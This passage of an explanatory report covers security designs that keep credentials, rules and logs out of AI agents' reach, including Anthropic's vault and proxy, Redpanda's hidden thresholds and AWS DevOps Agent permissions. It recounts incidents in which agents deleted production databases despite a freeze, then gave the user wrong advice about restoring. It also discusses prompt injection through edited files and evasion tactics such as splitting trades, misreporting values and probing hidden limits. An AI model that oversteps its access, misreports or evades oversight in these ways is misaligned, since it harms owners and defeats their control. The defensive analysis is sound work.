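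The log was exposed too, since code that runs beside a log may be able to change or delete it.

The design was also unreliable, because Anthropic lost the whole session when a container failed. Engineers could watch a stream of events from each container, but a bug in the harness, a lost packet and a failed container all looked the same. To learn more, they had to open a command line inside the container, which often held customers' data, so in practice they could not investigate. Like the engineers at Facebook and Rogers, they needed the broken system to diagnose the fault.

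### Splitting the container

Anthropic separated the parts so that each could fail, or be replaced, without taking the others down.

The session log now sits outside both the harness and the sandbox. It records every event in order, and the harness can add events but not rewrite earlier ones. On long jobs, the text can exceed what a model can process at once, so harnesses summarise or drop older material and sometimes lose something the model needs later. The log keeps the original, and the harness can fetch any part of it.

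The harness holds nothing that it would need after a crash. A replacement reads the log and continues from the last event.

The sandbox is now one tool among several. The harness sends it a name and an input, and receives text in return. If the container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can try again in a new container.

A vault stores the credentials for outside services. Many of these services connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools. When the model requests an MCP tool, the request goes to a proxy with a token identifying the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the service. Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the credential, whereas a cloud metadata service gives one to any program on the machine that sends a correctly formed request. According to Anthropic's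 *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the company encrypts credentials before storing them, and the vault releases them only for a signed request.

The new design is also faster. In the old one, every session had to wait for its container to start, even if the agent never ran any code. Now the model can begin as soon as the harness has read the pending events from the log. Anthropic reports that the median time to the first token of a response fell by roughly 60 percent, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5 percent of sessions exceed, fell by over 90 percent.

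Anthropic published only these relative figures and no measurement of how much harder the new design is to attack. But it had a commercial reason to separate the parts, as Bell had for separating its signalling.

### Limited tokens

A simpler fix is to leave the token in the container and restrict what it permits. Anthropic calls this an obvious step but does not rely on it alone. It protects the system only if the model cannot do much harm with a limited token, which may stop being true as models improve.

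The argument is convincing about theft, because code in the sandbox cannot copy a token that never enters it. But an agent that cannot read a token can still ask the proxy to use it, and a simple proxy will make any request the token permits. At Capital One, a proxy could have kept the intruder from copying the credential, but the bank would still have needed narrower permissions. In line with this, Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* tells customers to give each GitHub token the minimum permissions it needs.

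That minimum can be broad. The same page lists one GitHub permission, "repo", for copying a private repository (a project's folder of code), proposing changes to it and filing an issue (a ticket). An owner who wanted an agent only to file issues would also be letting it copy the code and propose changes. The owner can narrow this access by using another type of GitHub token with finer settings, or by adding a rule in the proxy that blocks everything except new issues.

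### Where the GitHub token sits

Anthropic's April post seems to contradict itself about GitHub tokens. It says that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, but also that Anthropic uses each repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox and then wires the token "into the local git remote". A remote is the address to which git, a program for tracking changes to code, sends those changes. People often include a token in that address, which git saves in an ordinary text file. If Anthropic did this, any code in the sandbox could read the token.

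Anthropic's *Managed Agents*, a guide supplied with its coding tool Claude Code, says the GitHub token is "never placed inside the container". Git's requests pass through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after they leave the sandbox. The current customer documentation, *Accessing GitHub*, is less detailed and leaves open whether the token enters the container. It says that Anthropic uses the token to copy the repository and send changes back, and that its API never returns the token to the customer.

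The April wording therefore probably meant that the git remote leads to this proxy, though Anthropic may have changed the design by June, when the guide was in circulation. Both documents are Anthropic's descriptions of its own service.

### Placeholders

Coding agents also use command-line programs that do not go through MCP and read a key from an environment variable. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that the variable in the sandbox contains a meaningless placeholder, which the program puts in its request. Once the request has left the sandbox, Anthropic's software swaps in the real key if the destination is on the customer's list of approved sites; otherwise, the site receives only the placeholder.

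Customers can also choose where in a request the software may swap a placeholder for the real key. Keys normally travel in a header, a labelled line at the top of the request, while the agent's own text travels in the body. By default the software makes the swap in both. If the placeholder for the ticket tracker's key ended up in a ticket's description, the real key would be visible there to everyone with access to the tracker. Restricting the swap to headers prevents this.

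Placeholders do not work with programs that process the key before sending it. Requests to AWS, for example, carry a signature calculated from the key, so using a placeholder makes the signature invalid. The swap also happens only in outgoing requests, so when a program exchanges a permanent key for a temporary token, the token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

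Cloudflare, which has offered sandboxes for agents since June 2025, lets customers program the proxy themselves by writing short functions that run whenever the agent contacts a particular site. In the company's example, the function adds a secret header to each request for an internal code repository, so the sandbox does not need even a placeholder for the secret. This is flexible, but the customer's security then depends on every such function, and a mistake in one could send a secret to the wrong place.

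The two companies' services can also work together. In the setup described in Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents*, the harness and model run at Anthropic while the sandbox runs in the customer's Cloudflare account, where each session has its own rules for outgoing traffic. This offers only limited secrecy, since Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* notes that each tool's inputs and outputs still pass to Anthropic because the model has to read the results.

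Other companies have adopted much the same method. Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, describes an agent on Google's Gemini platform whose GitHub program is given the word "dummy" as its token, which a proxy later replaces with the real one. Docker, which makes software for running containers, also gives the agent a placeholder, but one of its options turns this protection off for a common type of login and sends the real token into the sandbox. A customer therefore cannot assume that a product with a proxy keeps every credential out of the agent's reach.

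A proxy that inserts a key into an encrypted request has to decrypt the request first. It can therefore read everything that passes through it and use every key it inserts. Like an Orion server or a device-management console, it is a more valuable target for an intruder than any single workload.

### An outside test

Pluto Security, an AI security advisory company, tested Managed Agents from inside the sandbox in about April 2026. The company's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* reports that credentials in the vault never entered the sandbox and that the agent could not list them. The sandbox could not look up internet addresses itself, a firewall blocked direct connections, and the proxy checked a signed token on every request. All of the testers' attempts to get around these controls failed, including an attempt to use the address of a cloud metadata service.

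The vault protected only what customers had put in it. The agent could still read ordinary environment variables, attached files and its own standing instructions, including any passwords developers had left in them. Anthropic has since added the placeholders, but customers still have to use them.

Pluto Security mainly criticized the defaults. An agent set up from the quick-start guide had all eight built-in tools switched on, ran them without asking for approval, and could contact any site on the internet. It could not give away a credential from the vault, but a planted instruction could still make it send the shop's customer list to a stranger. Customers could prevent this by limiting the agent to a list of approved sites, as Anthropic recommends for production use.

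The tests also qualify the claim that nobody can rewrite the log. Code in the sandbox could not change it, but one key gave access to every agent, session and log in a customer's workspace, and anyone with it could permanently delete a session. If a developer left the key in a sandbox, an agent there could erase the record of its own work.

Pluto Security's favourable verdict on the vault is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own account, because Pluto has an interest in finding problems. However, the verdict comes from one team that tested the service in beta, and the service has changed since.

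### Redpanda's trading agents

A vault hides credentials, but a company may also want to hide the rules about what an agent may do and for whom. Redpanda, which sells software for moving data between systems, has built a platform for this. Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, define an out-of-band channel as a path through the infrastructure that carries identities, rules and records separately from the agent's own data. They give it three properties:

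- It is agent-inaccessible, so the agent can neither read it nor write to it.
- It is deterministic, so its settings fix its behaviour. A counter in a gateway enforces a limit of 10 trades an hour, whereas a model might misread or ignore the same limit in its prompt.
- It is interoperable, so information about who is asking can follow a request from a login service through a gateway to a database, without the agents having to repeat it.

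"Agent-inaccessible" means both unreachable and invisible, as those terms are used for older networks. But none of the properties requires the channel to keep working during an outage.

In Redpanda's demonstration, AI agents manage investments for several clients. One researches the market, another recommends trades, and a third places orders with a broker. They communicate only through message channels that Redpanda's software controls, and each agent's login works on only some of those channels. The research agent, for instance, cannot write to the channels that carry orders.

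When the agent that recommends trades requests a client's holdings, the gateway identifies the client from the agent's login and adds that identity to the request. The agent has no way to specify another client, so an injected instruction to look up somebody else's account fails.

The agent then writes a recommendation that includes the trade's estimated value. Software outside the agent compares this value with a dollar threshold. Smaller trades go straight to the agent that places orders, and larger ones wait for a person. The threshold does not appear in any prompt, and the agent writes the same recommendation whatever the threshold is.

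Akidau and colleagues claim that an agent cannot escape approval by misreporting a trade's value, because the check comes after the agent has finished. That order does not guarantee this, because the check uses the agent's own estimate. The check is reliable only if the platform also calculates the value independently or the broker cannot buy more than the stated amount. Akidau and colleagues do not explain which applies.

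An agent might also split a large trade into small ones. With an approval threshold of $5,000 and a limit of 10 trades an hour, it could trade nearly $50,000 an hour without anyone's approval. A daily limit on each client's total would prevent this, but an administrator would have to think of adding one.

Four Redpanda employees wrote the paper. They report a working demonstration but no attack tests or measurements, and they leave the question of how much time and money the design takes to later research. They also assume that administrators are trustworthy and that the rules are correct. The breaches at Stryker and Capital One give reason for caution about both assumptions. Redpanda's design protects against a misled agent, but it would still enforce a bad rule.

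### Logs that the agent cannot write

Redpanda's software itself records each step of a trade, from the first market search to the broker's confirmation, so an agent cannot omit or invent a step. The paper calls the record "tamper-proof", which is fair as far as agents are concerned, but its threat model does not cover a dishonest administrator.

*Faramesh*, a design for a checkpoint that every action must pass, keeps its log as a hash chain, which can expose changes, including those made by administrators. Each entry includes a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so if somebody alters entry 17, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 18. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later entry. An administrator who controls the whole log could do that, so an auditor should keep a recent fingerprint somewhere the administrator doesn't control.

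*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) also provides timings, which Redpanda does not. On a single workstation, checking and recording an action took a median of 2.24 milliseconds, and 9.61 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. An agent that took 500 actions would therefore spend a second or two on checks. If a check fails or times out, the system refuses or postpones the action, so a broken checkpoint would stop every agent that depends on it.

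The program that carries out actions is supposed to accept only those with a signed permit from the checkpoint. Fatmi reports that none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, but also that about 7 in 10,000 attempts in normal operation ran without a valid permit, which Fatmi attributes to faults deliberately introduced in the test. The two results are hard to reconcile, and both come from the system's developer.

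### The service mesh

Akidau and colleagues consider the service mesh the closest precedent outside AI. Large websites often consist of many small programs that call one another. If each team builds its own login checks, encryption and logging, one careless team can leave a gap. A service mesh routes each program's traffic through a small proxy beside it, called a sidecar, and a central control plane supplies the sidecars with rules. Istio, a well-known service mesh, uses the Envoy proxy for its sidecars.

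Suppose the web shop has separate programs for checkout, payments and product photos, and a rule that only checkout may contact payments. If an intruder takes over the photo program and sends a payment request, the sidecar beside the payments program rejects it. The payments program's developers did not have to write that check. The check works only if no network path bypasses the sidecar, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

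Agents are harder to govern with a list of permitted requests than ordinary programs are. A checkout program makes the same few kinds of request every day, so an administrator can list them. An agent's requests depend on its task and on what it has just read. A short list will block some of its legitimate work, and lengthening the list will permit more harm.

### A rule-checker beside each agent

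*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, University of Chicago, 2026) adapts the sidecar to agent security. A policy service that agents cannot reach would send rules to a sidecar beside each agent. The sidecar would intercept every tool call, message and outside request, and could allow it, remove part of it, refuse it or ask a person. The design borrows from Ethane, a 2007 network design in which a central controller turned written policies into rules for simple switches.

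Fixed rules settle the clear cases. Others go to a second mechanism that uses context, such as what the user wanted, how sensitive the data is and what the agent has done recently. Tran and colleagues include it because a fixed rule can keep an agent away from an unapproved site but cannot stop it from sharing too much with an approved one. For example, an agent may properly send medical details to a health service but not to a restaurant where it is booking a table.

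Judging context can require another language model, which brings back some of the original weakness. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate the context the agent supplies to get a harmful request approved. They do not extend the protection to incoming text, which they consider much harder to check. The paper is a proposal and reports no measurements.

Cloudflare's credential injection is narrower than either of these designs. It can keep a secret out of the sandbox and limit which sites an agent contacts, but customers have to design and program any further checks themselves. Redpanda's gateways include tools for attaching identities and enforcing limits, and Tran and colleagues try to address whether a disclosure is appropriate. Each addition covers more kinds of harm but gives administrators more rules to get right.

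The designs would also behave differently in an outage. In the Chicago proposal, the policy service takes no part in individual decisions, so if it failed, the sidecars could keep applying the last rules they received. The workloads would then have static stability, with the usual risk that the rules are out of date.

### A coding agent files a ticket

Coding agents already work with ticket trackers. Anthropic says Atlassian, for instance, has put them into Jira. The following example combines Anthropic's vault and proxy with a central policy service like the one in the Chicago proposal.

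While fixing the shop's checkout page, the agent finds that refunds sometimes fail. To file a ticket, the model writes a request to the tracker's "create ticket" tool. The request contains a title, a description and a few lines from an error report, one of which includes a customer's email address.

The harness logs the request and passes it to the proxy with the session's token. The proxy uses the token to identify the shop's coding agent. It already has the relevant rules from the policy service. Coding agents may create up to 20 tickets an hour in the shop's project but may not delete them, and tickets must not contain customers' email addresses. The proxy removes the address and allows the rest.

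The proxy then fetches the tracker's key from the vault, adds it to the header and sends the request. The tracker creates ticket 4127 and returns the number. The proxy passes the number to the harness, which logs it and gives it to the model.

| Part of the system | What it receives | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The task, the code, the tool's name and the ticket number | The tracker's key and the list of rules |
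| Proxy | The ticket's text, the session's identity, the rules and the key | The rest of the agent's work, unless another program supplies it |
| Policy service | The owner's rules and a record of the proxy's decisions | The key |
| Log | The agent's request, the proxy's decision and the result | The key |
| Tracker | The edited ticket and a valid key | Whether an injected instruction influenced the text |

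The log contains the agent's original request, including the customer's email address, so companies have to restrict access to the log. Akidau and colleagues let an agent that analyses logs read only the records it has permission to see.

If the agent later tries to delete ticket 4127, the proxy refuses, and in Redpanda's design the agent would receive an ordinary tool error. A product can give the agent more detail, as in NVIDIA's *Set Up a Sandbox of Claude Code with a Custom GitHub Policy*, where a proxy lets the agent read from GitHub but blocks its attempt to change a file. The agent then reads the proxy's log and correctly reports that a network rule, not a weak token, caused the failure. This saves the owner some time, but it also tells a misled agent which rule is blocking it.

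### Permitted actions with harmful content

Suppose the agent found the refund problem in a file that an attacker had edited. The attacker's text leads the agent to write in the ticket, "To fix this, turn off the check on refund amounts." The coding agent may create tickets, the project is the right one, the hourly total is below 20, and the text contains no email address. Every policy check passes, and the tracker receives the advice under the shop's account.

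A separate channel cannot remove the ticket's text, because that text has to reach its readers. Fatmi explicitly excludes whether an action's intent is correct, because a fixed rule cannot determine this. Pluto Security similarly concludes that a vault removes the danger of token theft but leaves the danger that the tools an agent already has will be misused.

Actions that look harmless individually can also do harm together. An agent's job might allow it to read a confidential customer file and later file a ticket that an outside contractor can read. Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that checks must therefore consider what happened earlier in a session. Once the agent had read the file, the system would block it from sending anything outside the company.

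This rule does not depend on recognising the confidential details in the ticket, so rewording them would not get past it. But the rule would also block an unrelated ticket about a spelling mistake. CaMeL can be more selective because it tracks individual values. Tallam measured parts of the rule-checking software but has not yet tested the whole system with live agents.

The bad advice in the refund ticket contains nothing confidential, so Tallam's rule would let it through. A developer who reads the ticket may recognise the mistake. If another agent with permission to change the checkout code reads it, the advice becomes part of that agent's input, and a bad change could reach customers unless a person has to approve it first.

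## Agents that hold administrative powers, and whether controls should be hidden from them, 2025 to 2026

Companies now let AI agents repair cloud systems, deploy code and call providers' interfaces with working credentials. Such an agent is both a workload and an administrator. It reads text that strangers may have written, and it sends the commands that an out-of-band design is supposed to keep workloads from sending.

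Suppose an agent that administers the web shop has to read the shop's error log to investigate a fault. If a visitor's search fails, the text they typed may end up in the log, and so in the model's input. The agent cannot follow the NCSC's "browse-down" rule, which keeps untrusted material off the administrator's machine, because reading the log is part of its job.

### AWS DevOps Agent

AWS DevOps Agent investigates faults in customers' cloud systems and proposes repairs. AWS (2026) announced its general release in early April. At first, the only changes the agent could make were opening tickets and support cases, and AWS listed this restriction first among its safeguards against prompt injection. AWS also warned that people who can edit logs or the labels on cloud resources could plant instructions there.

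On 25 August 2026 AWS added "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to carry out. According to the company's *What's new*, actions that create or change resources are off by default. A customer who turns them on gives up part of the earlier safeguard and relies on a series of permission checks.

The customer first gives the agent a role. The ready-made policy for it, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows almost every action on every resource, except in nine services that mostly manage accounts, identities and credentials. That is a very broad grant, but the agent never uses all of it at once. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, explains that the role is only a ceiling. When an operator approves an operation, AWS issues temporary credentials for that operation and the resources it affects. AWS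 builds these credentials only from its own list of supported actions, so an operation has to pass three tests:

role's permissions ∩ AWS's supported actions ∩ operator's approval

The symbol ∩ means that the operation must be in all three sets. AWS also blocks some operations that meet this condition. The agent may not delete resources such as databases, change the boundaries that limit its own permissions, or hand a role to another service, which could indirectly give the agent extra powers. An operator's approval does not override these restrictions.

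Takayama tested the feature on two deliberately broken systems. In one, a missing firewall rule had cut an application off from its database. The agent found the fault and proposed restoring the rule. The role permitted this action, but the agent could not take it because it was not on AWS's list. In the other system, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, Takayama pressed a button to give it, the agent added the route, and the application recovered.

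A wrong route could just as easily take the shop offline, and the ban on deletions would not prevent that. The operator has to understand the change but may be relying on the agent's own explanation. AWS records the name of the operator who approved each action, which gives that person some reason to read the request.

These checks cover AWS's own operations. Customers can also connect their own tools, which AWS warns may not have the same controls.

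### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service on which people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, who was testing the service. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

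The freeze apparently depended on the agent's obedience, since the agent still had the access to delete the data. After the deletion, it told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he tried it and recovered the data. SaaStr later noted that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and restoration, so it could not have guided him to the right method.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had backups that could restore a whole project with one click, according to The Stack. The backups survived, but the agent may have had the power to delete them too.

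Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, which serve real users, and by starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that developers now move changes into production by hand, although Replit plans to let the agent help with this later. But an app may use a different database if its owner has added a connection to one, according to Replit's guide. An owner who adds a connection to live data could therefore give the agent access to it again.

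### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Crane was using the coding tool Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. The agent found an access token stored on his machine and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

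According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane said that he had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway had not warned him it could also delete data. Railway largely accepted this criticism. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab said the token covered Crane's entire account, the broadest level Railway offers. Narrower tokens were available, but the process for creating a token did not make the choice clear.

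The same request removed the volume's ordinary backups, so one credential could delete both the live data and the copies. Railway recovered the data from disaster backups it kept at another site.

Reports disagree about how much data was recovered. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data, and Tom's Hardware says the recovery was apparently complete. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says that a three-month gap remained. PocketOS's latest outside backup was three months old, so the article may describe an earlier stage of the recovery, before Railway helped.

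Railway's web dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the API that the agent called deleted volumes immediately. The safeguard therefore failed Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked. Railway has since added the delay to the API and to backup deletions.

### Agent error or configuration error?

In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one AWS region. It lasted 13 hours, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that an engineer had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment".

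Amazon rejected this account and blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said the company's AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, and that nobody had required the usual approval from a second person.

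The Decoder reported that employees also described a second outage, involving another Amazon agent. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

The two accounts of the December interruption can both be true. Kiro's choice would explain why the environment was deleted, and the misconfigured role would explain why Kiro could delete it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But an agent, unlike an ordinary script, may choose a deletion that nobody asked for. Permissions acceptable for an experienced engineer may therefore be too broad for an agent the engineer uses.

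The argument over PocketOS was similar. Crane said he had given the agent explicit safety rules, while Abdelwahab described an agent that treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Whatever the cause, Replit, Railway and Amazon all responded by changing their platforms or procedures. Amazon, for instance, began requiring a colleague's review for access to production systems.

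### Separate rights to read, propose and apply

One way to limit an agent's power is to divide a repair into three jobs with different permissions. The shop's agent could read logs and settings and add a proposed change to a queue. A separate program would hold the credential for making changes and use it only after somebody approved the proposal. Railway's "staged changes" work roughly this way, since users see a list of differences and nothing takes effect until they deploy it.

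Read-only access still carries some risk. AWS DevOps Agent does not filter personal information out of its summaries, so it could copy a customer's details from an error log into a chat.

Approval should come from outside the agent's session. If the model decides whether someone has approved a change, an injected email could mislead it by claiming that the owner has agreed. With AWS's design, that claim produces no credential. The approval screen should also show the actual request, because an agent might describe it incorrectly.

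Temporary credentials help only if the agent cannot use broader ones. AWS explains that when customers run an agent on its AgentCore service, one role applies to everything the agent does, and they cannot narrow that role for a single run in the service's settings. The agent's program can request narrower credentials for each task, but these give little protection if the model can run code that still uses the original role.

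Changing backups or permission settings should require authority the agent does not hold. The shop could keep its backups in a separate account, where the production system can add copies but cannot delete them. A delay on deletions also helps, but only if someone notices in time. If an agent deletes a database at 4 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday, before an office closed for the weekend reopens.

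### Stopping an agent

Suppose the agent is moving the shop's 12,000 customer records to a new database in 24 batches of 500. After ten batches, the owner sees that the addresses are coming out garbled.

She can ask the agent to stop. AWS has let customers send messages to a running investigation since 31 August. An agent that complies can finish its current step, reverse its changes and report where it stopped, which may leave the least to clean up. But the message is an in-band control, and the model may not follow it, just as Replit's agent did not follow the freeze. Abdelwahab adds that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse trying to fix it. Railway had a reason to stress the agent's part in the accident, but the risk is a good reason to have another way to stop the agent.

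Shutting down the harness stops the model from issuing more commands but does not cancel one already sent. If the eleventh batch has reached the new database, the database may still finish it, so the owner will find either 5,000 or 5,500 garbled records there.

Shutting down only the sandbox may not stop the agent. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, for example, the model can carry on in a new container. The design-software company Figma also replaces unhealthy environments, according to the abstract of Figma engineer Pratik Agarwal's QCon AI talk, *Beyond the Sandbox* (2026). Such recovery is useful after a crash, so the owner needs a way to mark a session as deliberately ended, and also has to switch off anything that could start a new one. AWS's custom agents, for instance, can run on a schedule or in response to an event from a connected service.

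Cutting the network leaves the agent's files and memory in place, so the owner can examine them if an attack is suspected. But if the connection fails halfway through the eleventh batch, the agent may not learn whether the batch arrived, and sending it again could create 500 duplicates. Agarwal's abstract describes repeating a tool's side effects as a "fundamentally different problem" from reconnecting to a session. A common remedy is to number each batch so the database can detect a repeat. The owner must also block the right connection, since tool calls may go through a proxy that does not use the sandbox's network.

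Withdrawing credentials is more selective. The owner can remove the agent's write permission but leave its read permission, so the agent can still report which batches it finished. However, the database may already have accepted a batch, and a copied temporary credential may work until it expires. The agent may also have access to credentials that the owner has forgotten, like the token on Crane's machine.

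AWS customers can replace the agent's credential for a connected service without disconnecting the service. This is convenient for routine security, but the agent keeps its access. To end that access, the owner would have to disconnect the service or cancel the credential without supplying another.

If there is time, an operator could remove the agent's write access, ask it for a report, compare the report with a log that the agent cannot change, and then shut down the harness. If the damage is growing quickly, it is safer to revoke the agent's credentials and shut down the harness at once, then clean up afterwards. The stop controls should be in an account that the agent does not administer, because an agent whose job is to repair outages might otherwise treat its own shutdown as an outage and try to reverse it.

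### The case for hiding controls

An agent cannot adapt to a control that it cannot observe. Suppose the shop lets an agent pay refunds of up to £50 without approval. If the agent knows this, it may split a £90 refund into two of £45, not out of malice but because that satisfies the customer faster. If it does not know the limit, it has no figure to stay under, and an attacker who has misled it cannot make it reveal one.

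Akidau and colleagues defend Redpanda's hidden approval threshold and conclude that an agent should not be able to read rules it doesn't need to know.

Hidden monitoring can also give the company better information. If an agent can tell which refunds the owner reviews, it may handle those differently, and she will learn little from her reviews about how it handles the others.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

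The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not depend on a secret method, because the enemy might capture the method. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. A key is a suitable secret because it has too many possible values to guess and its owner can easily change it.

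A refund limit is much easier to discover. If it is a whole number of pounds from 1 to 1,000, and the agent can see whether each refund goes straight through, the agent can find the limit in at most ten attempts by halving the remaining range each time. Hiding the outcomes would make this harder, but the agent might still infer them from a customer's reply or the shop's accounts.

Companies also publish much of what they might want to hide. AWS has published the text of its ready-made policy, and Takayama's article describes the operations that the agent refuses. A model may have been trained on such material, and an agent with web access can look it up. Akidau and colleagues have themselves disclosed that Redpanda's platform has an approval threshold, although not the amount.

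Openness also helps customers. Takayama could see both the role's permissions and the narrower permissions in the agent's session, and so could work out why the firewall repair had failed.

### Refusals and retries

When a control refuses a request, the agent learns that some boundary exists. Designers can withhold the reason, as Redpanda does by returning an ordinary tool error, but the agent then cannot tell a refusal from a fault such as a brief network failure, so it cannot know whether retrying would help. An agent that keeps failing may also look for another route to its goal, which is dangerous if it has access to a forgotten token.

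In October 2026 AWS published a new template for the agent's role that contained all the permissions needed to obtain temporary credentials, so that approved actions would no longer fail at that stage. An agent that saw only "access denied" could not have told whether the cause was a configuration mistake of this kind or an intended refusal.

AWS's agent is designed to explain a refusal and, where possible, to tell the operator how to do the job by hand. This helps an honest operator, but a misled agent also learns from it. The Replit accident shows that too little information can do harm as well. An agent without the documentation for the restore function gave its user the wrong advice in an emergency, although nobody seems to have hidden the function on purpose.

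### Existence and settings

A control's settings can be hidden from an agent without hiding that the control exists. The shop could tell its agent that large refunds need approval without giving the threshold. The agent could then explain a delay to a customer and would know not to retry, but would not know what figure to stay under. This is usually better than hiding the control altogether, because an agent that knows roughly what it may do wastes less effort on forbidden actions.

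The owner can also choose controls that work even when the agent knows the settings. One is a daily limit on the total refunded, as with split trades. Another is to review 5 percent of refunds at random. An agent that knows the percentage still doesn't know which refunds she will check, so the random selection serves the same purpose as Kerckhoffs's key. The chance that 50 improper refunds would all escape review is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent.

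Secrecy is still useful where disclosure would directly help an attacker, as with passwords, which refunds get reviewed, or the exact settings of a fraud filter. It should supplement a control that works without it, since the owner may not find out that the secret has leaked.

Redpanda's demonstration does not show how much hiding helps, because Akidau and colleagues did not compare agents that knew the limit with agents that did not. Researchers could test this by giving the same queue of refund requests to three groups of agents: one that knows nothing about the limit, one that knows it exists, and one that knows the amount. If refunds just under £50 became common only in the third group, that would support hiding the amount. If the first group made many more retries than the second, that would count against hiding the limit's existence.
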